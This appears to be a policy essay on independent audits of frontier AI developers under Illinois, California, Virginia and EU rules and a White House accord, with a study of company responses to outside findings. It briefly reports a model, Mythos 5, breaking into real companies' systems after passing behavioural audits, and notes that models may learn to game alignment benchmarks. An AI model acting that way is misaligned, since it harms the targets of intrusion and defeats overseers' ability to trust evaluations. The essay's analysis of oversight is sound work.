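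The hardest objection to answer is that auditors may lack power over the company they audit. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges replies that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors treat an unjustified refusal of access as a reason for an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do. Without legal backing, auditors can publish that conclusion, but it will affect the company only if customers, investors or governments act on it.

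## Audit laws and pledges, and how companies respond to outside findings

Illinois will be the first American state to require independent audits of AI developers. From January 2028, its SB 315 will require the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year. California has passed two laws about AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, and Virginia's HB 797 has started a study of how to license them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers outside evaluators. Six companies have promised the White House that each will hire an auditor by the end of 2026.

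An auditor can check whether a developer has kept its promises or whether its model is safe. A developer can keep every promise in a weak framework and still release a dangerous model.

| Rule or pledge | Whom it covers | What outsiders check | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Whether the developer follows the Act and its own framework | Fines of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
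| California SB 813 | Organisations that the state designates to verify AI systems | Compliance with state law | Yearly reports to the state |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | Nothing directly, since the law regulates the auditors | Only registered auditors may work |
| Virginia HB 797 | A state commission | Nothing yet | Possible licensing bill in 2027 |
| EU code of practice | Developers that sign it | The model's dangerous capabilities | Helps to show compliance with the EU's AI Act |
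| White House accord | SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic | Not defined | None, since the accord is voluntary |

### What an Illinois auditor checks

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in July 2026. The audit requirement applies from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after a developer first meets the conditions on revenue and computing, whichever is later. A start-up with little revenue needs no audit, even if its model is as powerful as those of developers that do.

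The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which requires a large developer to:

1. write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk;
2. publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model, including how far outside evaluators took part;
3. send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally;
4. make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about how it follows its framework.

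A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control. An auditor therefore has no duty to examine bias, privacy or emotional dependence.

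The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased weights and the developer's internal use of its own models, but the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each one. The Act doesn't set a minimum level for any threshold or safeguard, so the developer largely writes the standard that the auditor applies.

Suppose two developers each have a model that gives beginners significant help with biological weapons. The first has promised to put filters on any such model but switches them on two months late. The second has promised filters only for a model that can invent a new pathogen, so it uses none. An auditor would probably have to report the first developer for a material deviation and could give the second a clean report, even though the second's model is more dangerous.

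Existing frameworks leave plenty of room for this, as their low scores in the study by Stelling and colleagues suggest. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades the leading companies and concludes that their frameworks have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority over decisions.

Under the Act, a developer can also change its framework without anyone's approval, as long as it publishes any material change within 30 days and justifies it. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports on a review that found the leading companies had quietly backed away from some of their safety protocols. If a company drops a promise to pause, as critics say Anthropic did in version 3 of its policy, an auditor can't fault it for not pausing.

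### Why audit compliance at all

Legislators had a good reason not to write a specific safety test into the Illinois Act, since the test could have been useless before any auditor applied it. SWE-bench Verified lost its value after about 18 months, which is also the time between the Act's signing and the start of its audits.

Safety tests are less mature than coding tests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. She argues that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. When a model does well on an alignment benchmark, it is hard to tell whether training taught it to game the benchmark. Cotra still thinks outside evaluators can do valuable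 work, but she argues that standards can't develop while the evidence for safety rests on judgements that outsiders can't inspect.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital-rights group, takes a similar view of the science in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). It calls reliable evaluations "notoriously difficult" to construct and finds little agreement on the key risks or how they might arise.

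An auditor can check whether a promised filter is running without settling any of this. Anthropic's eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers and its lapse in monitoring agents with access to sensitive resources were both failures to carry out a promised safeguard. Careless execution can make a good safeguard fail as thoroughly as bad design can, and compliance audits are well suited to finding it.

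But a compliance audit gives much less assurance when the methods it covers may not work. Anthropic's behavioural audits of Mythos 5 before release gave no warning that the model would break into real companies' systems. If the company had promised those audits in its framework, an Illinois auditor would have correctly reported that it carried them out, but that report would not have been evidence that the model was safe.

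The ban on misleading statements gives the auditor one way to go beyond the framework, because deciding whether "the risk is low" is misleading requires looking at the evidence for it. Such a case might resemble METR's October review of Anthropic, in which METR thought the company's conclusion was probably right but its evidence was far from adequate. The Act exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, so an overconfident claim would probably be exempt, but a claim that contradicted the developer's own test results would not.

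### Access, publication and penalties in Illinois

The auditor must receive all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. The Act doesn't mention a right to test the model. An auditor could argue that testing is necessary to check a statement about risk, but the developer could offer its own test records instead. The developer may also require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.

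The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls and report any material deviations from the Act. The report must also name the people who did the work and disclose their conflicts of interest, methods and the kind of information they saw. It doesn't have to state an assurance level, but a careful reader could estimate one from these details.

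Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact trade secrets and anything that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and it must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also get the redacted copy, so the officials who enforce the Act may see no more than the public does. The Act exempts unredacted reports that the state holds from freedom-of-information requests, which suggests that its drafters expected officials to obtain some of them.

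*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends giving the full report, including its confidential parts, to both the company and the body that oversees the auditors. The public would get a structured statement of the result, its limits and the boundaries of the evaluation. This arrangement would let an outsider judge each redaction, which Brundage and colleagues also propose.

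Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) of the law firm Skadden explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The fine is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Anthropic took in $1 million about every 11 minutes in the second quarter of 2026. A published finding that a developer broke its own rules could easily cost the developer more than the fine, particularly if business customers read the finding.

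The auditor's recommendations aren't binding, and no release depends on the audit's result. Section 10 doesn't set a deadline for the audit, so the first reports may appear well into 2028 and describe models that the developer has already replaced.

The earlier frontier-model laws in California and New York require developers to describe their use of outside assessors but, unlike the Illinois law, don't require an audit. Illinois borrowed many of its law's core duties from them, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

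Illinois would let a developer follow a federal law instead if that law required substantially equivalent audits. Congress has not passed such a law, though House members have introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925).

### Rules for auditors in California and Virginia

California began by regulating auditors. SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026 (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). Under it, the state's Government Operations Agency will convene working groups to establish standards and procedures for independent verification organisations, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. AB 1405 creates a state registry and bars anyone not on it from offering or carrying out an AI audit.

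The two laws set conditions for auditors, but they don't give developers a duty like the one in Illinois. CIO Dive reports that the registry will have standards for independence, transparency and integrity, and that the verification organisations will assess whether AI systems comply with state law. The late-August version of the California Legislature's *SB 813* requires the agency to report the working groups' findings to the legislature. It also requires each designated organisation to report yearly, starting at least 12 months after its designation.

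An earlier version of the bill would have created a commission to write two sets of standards, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Minimum standards would have covered whether a system met California's legal requirements, and advanced standards whether it substantially exceeded them and reflected the best emerging practice. An auditor could then have told the public that a developer obeyed the law but did nothing more. The working groups could still adopt this distinction, and it would help, because readers may otherwise mistake a certificate of compliance for a certificate of safety.

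Virginia is at an earlier stage. HB 797 directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to investigate and recommend legislation for licensing auditors under an existing or new agency. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027.

Registration and licensing can keep out incompetent auditors and those with obvious conflicts of interest. They can't supply a method for measuring safety where none exists, although state approval of an auditor may lead people to think one does. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most serious risks and "do more to protect AI companies than people". For instance, a developer facing a lawsuit would want to cite a clean report from a registered auditor, even if the auditor had only checked paperwork.

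### The European code

The EU's code of practice comes closer to examining the model itself. It calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, doesn't specify what that means. A developer could argue that a few days of black-box testing are appropriate, while an evaluator who wanted to rule out a hidden ability could argue for a month with the weights.

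In Illinois, the auditor's task is fairly clear, but the developer controls the standard. Under the European code, outsiders examine the model's capabilities, which matter most, but nobody has settled how well they must be able to examine them. A regulator could combine the two approaches by having one outsider test the model with a defined level of access and another check the company's records and promises.

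### The White House accord

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House on 29 September 2026. It contained four commitments but no dates. The dates came on 3 December, after the companies had met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what each company has promised.

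By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

So the companies are due to hire their auditors a month before they have the standards for the controls the auditors might check. This could work well if the auditors help expose gaps in the standards, but an auditor who helps write a standard shouldn't then judge the company by it.

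The list of commitments leaves most of the important terms undefined:

- what the auditor must examine, and against which standard;
- whether the auditor gets to test models or only reads documents;
- who counts as external, and whether a firm that sells the company other services would qualify;
- whether anybody outside the company sees the findings;
- what happens if the auditor finds a serious problem.

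The accord also sets no deadline for finishing an audit. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract on 31 December, and Anthropic and OpenAI may already have kept theirs through their agreements with embedded evaluators.

Still, the accord covers companies that have been less open to outsiders than Anthropic and OpenAI, a year before the Illinois audits begin. Because its dates are public, journalists can also ask on 1 January whom each company has hired.

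A voluntary accord needs someone to notice when a company breaks it, and the government may not be a reliable judge. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had gained informal influence over the federal testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CAISSI is an independent division of the Commerce Department, but its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Any government may want to know what its testers have found, but officials could also press the testers to go easy on a favoured company or to find fault with one that has displeased them.

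### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic had been circulating its own bill in Congress, and Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It would not require evaluators to have a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also override some state laws.

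One argument against licensing evaluators is that very few people can evaluate a frontier model, and a licensing board that started work before anyone had agreed on good methods might approve the wrong ones. But without a licence or a registry like California's, a developer could hire an undemanding evaluator, and the public would have trouble telling that evaluator from a rigorous one.

The court requirement also has a sensible purpose, which is to prevent officials from blocking a company's model for political reasons. The reports about CAISSI make this a real concern. However, the requirement places the burden of proof on the government when evidence is weakest. Even with non-public data, METR could not settle whether Anthropic's July models had crossed an early-warning threshold. Evidence that unclear would hardly persuade a judge that a catastrophe was imminent. "Imminent" is also a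 poor fit for biological weapons, because an attacker might need months of laboratory work after getting a model's help.

Anthropic conceded that the wording of the clause on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. The new wording matters because a broad override of state laws could cancel the Illinois audits before the first one takes place.

### How often companies act on what outsiders find

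A law can bring an auditor into the building, but the audit helps only if somebody acts on the result. Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh and two colleagues looked for evidence of such action in the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which the Harvard research centre published on 18 November 2026. They sorted the findings in several steps:

1. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.
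2. They classified 211 of these as adverse. An adverse finding had to be empirical, concern an identifiable model or developer, and describe something that might be a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own published frameworks.
3. They checked which of the adverse findings met criteria for significant risk that they had set in advance, and 179 did.
4. They searched for a public response from the company to each of the 179.

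A response counted only if it was specific and proportionate. The company had to document a particular measure, such as a model change, a new safeguard or an access restriction, and explicitly attribute it to the finding. Casper and colleagues found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings (86%).

They also looked for policy effects from all 211 adverse findings. They documented some uptake for 40 (19%), but only one case involved binding action. Binding action is strikingly rare given that governments have paid for a good deal of this testing.

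Using the companies' own frameworks to define a hazard makes the result harder to dismiss, because a company can't easily reply that it considers the hazard harmless. It also means the count probably misses harms that the frameworks leave out, such as bias.

The study's main limit is that it counts an unpublished response as no response. For example, OpenAI repaired GPT-6.2 Astra's missing refusals after SecureBio reported them. SecureBio's test took place after the study's cut-off, but under the study's definition the repair would count only if OpenAI itself documented it and credited the finding. The study also doesn't count it as a response when a company publishes an outsider's bad result in its model card, unless the company changes something as well.

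Unpublished fixes are probably common. Government institutes often report faults privately before a release, and a developer may not disclose a new filter for security reasons. A developer may also fix a fault while training its next model without ever linking the fix to the report that prompted it.

Companies publicly dealt with 25 of the 179 findings. To have dealt with a majority, they would have had to make at least 65 more repairs, over 40% of the remaining 154, without publishing or crediting them, which is possible. The 86% therefore can't be read as the share of findings that companies ignored. Casper and colleagues conclude only that there is limited public evidence of consistent responses that outsiders can attribute and verify.

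Even if companies fix the flaws that outsiders report, the lack of public evidence is a problem. When a company doesn't publish a fix, customers, legislators and rival developers with the same flaw can't tell whether it made one. The evaluator often can't either, and may spend scarce time retesting for a flaw that the company fixed months earlier.

### What other industries require after a finding

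Casper and colleagues compared evaluation organisations with established oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that AI companies might respond more consistently if evaluators had formal mechanisms, inspired by those industries, for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up.

American aviation provides an example of a formal process for responding to outside findings. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but can't order anyone to change an aircraft or a procedure. When it sends a safety recommendation to the Department of Transportation, however, the department must reply in writing within 90 days, saying whether it will adopt the recommendation and, if not, why.

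The Illinois Act provides some of these mechanisms for the auditor that a developer hires. The auditor gets access to materials, and the next year's audit can verify whether the developer has corrected a deviation. But the developer doesn't have to respond to the auditor's recommendations. The attorney general can sue over a violation of the Act, but that doesn't help if the auditor finds a danger that the framework doesn't cover.

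Findings by anyone else have even less force. Most of the reports that Casper and colleagues collected came from people who were not legally appointed auditors. Members of the public will be able to report critical safety incidents to Illinois, and the state may review those reports. But an academic who finds a way around a model's biological safeguards will usually have no incident to report, because most of the Act's definitions require harm to have already occurred.

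Requiring developers to reply to outside findings would fill much of this gap. They could have 90 days to answer any significant finding from a recognised evaluator, either by naming the change they had made or by explaining why they had made none. Sensitive details would go only to a regulator. The workload would be modest, since 211 adverse findings in 42 months is about five a month for the whole industry. Some companies would no doubt send empty replies. But the requirement could take effect before anyone agrees on how to measure a model's safety, and it would show how many of those 154 unanswered findings had led to a fix.
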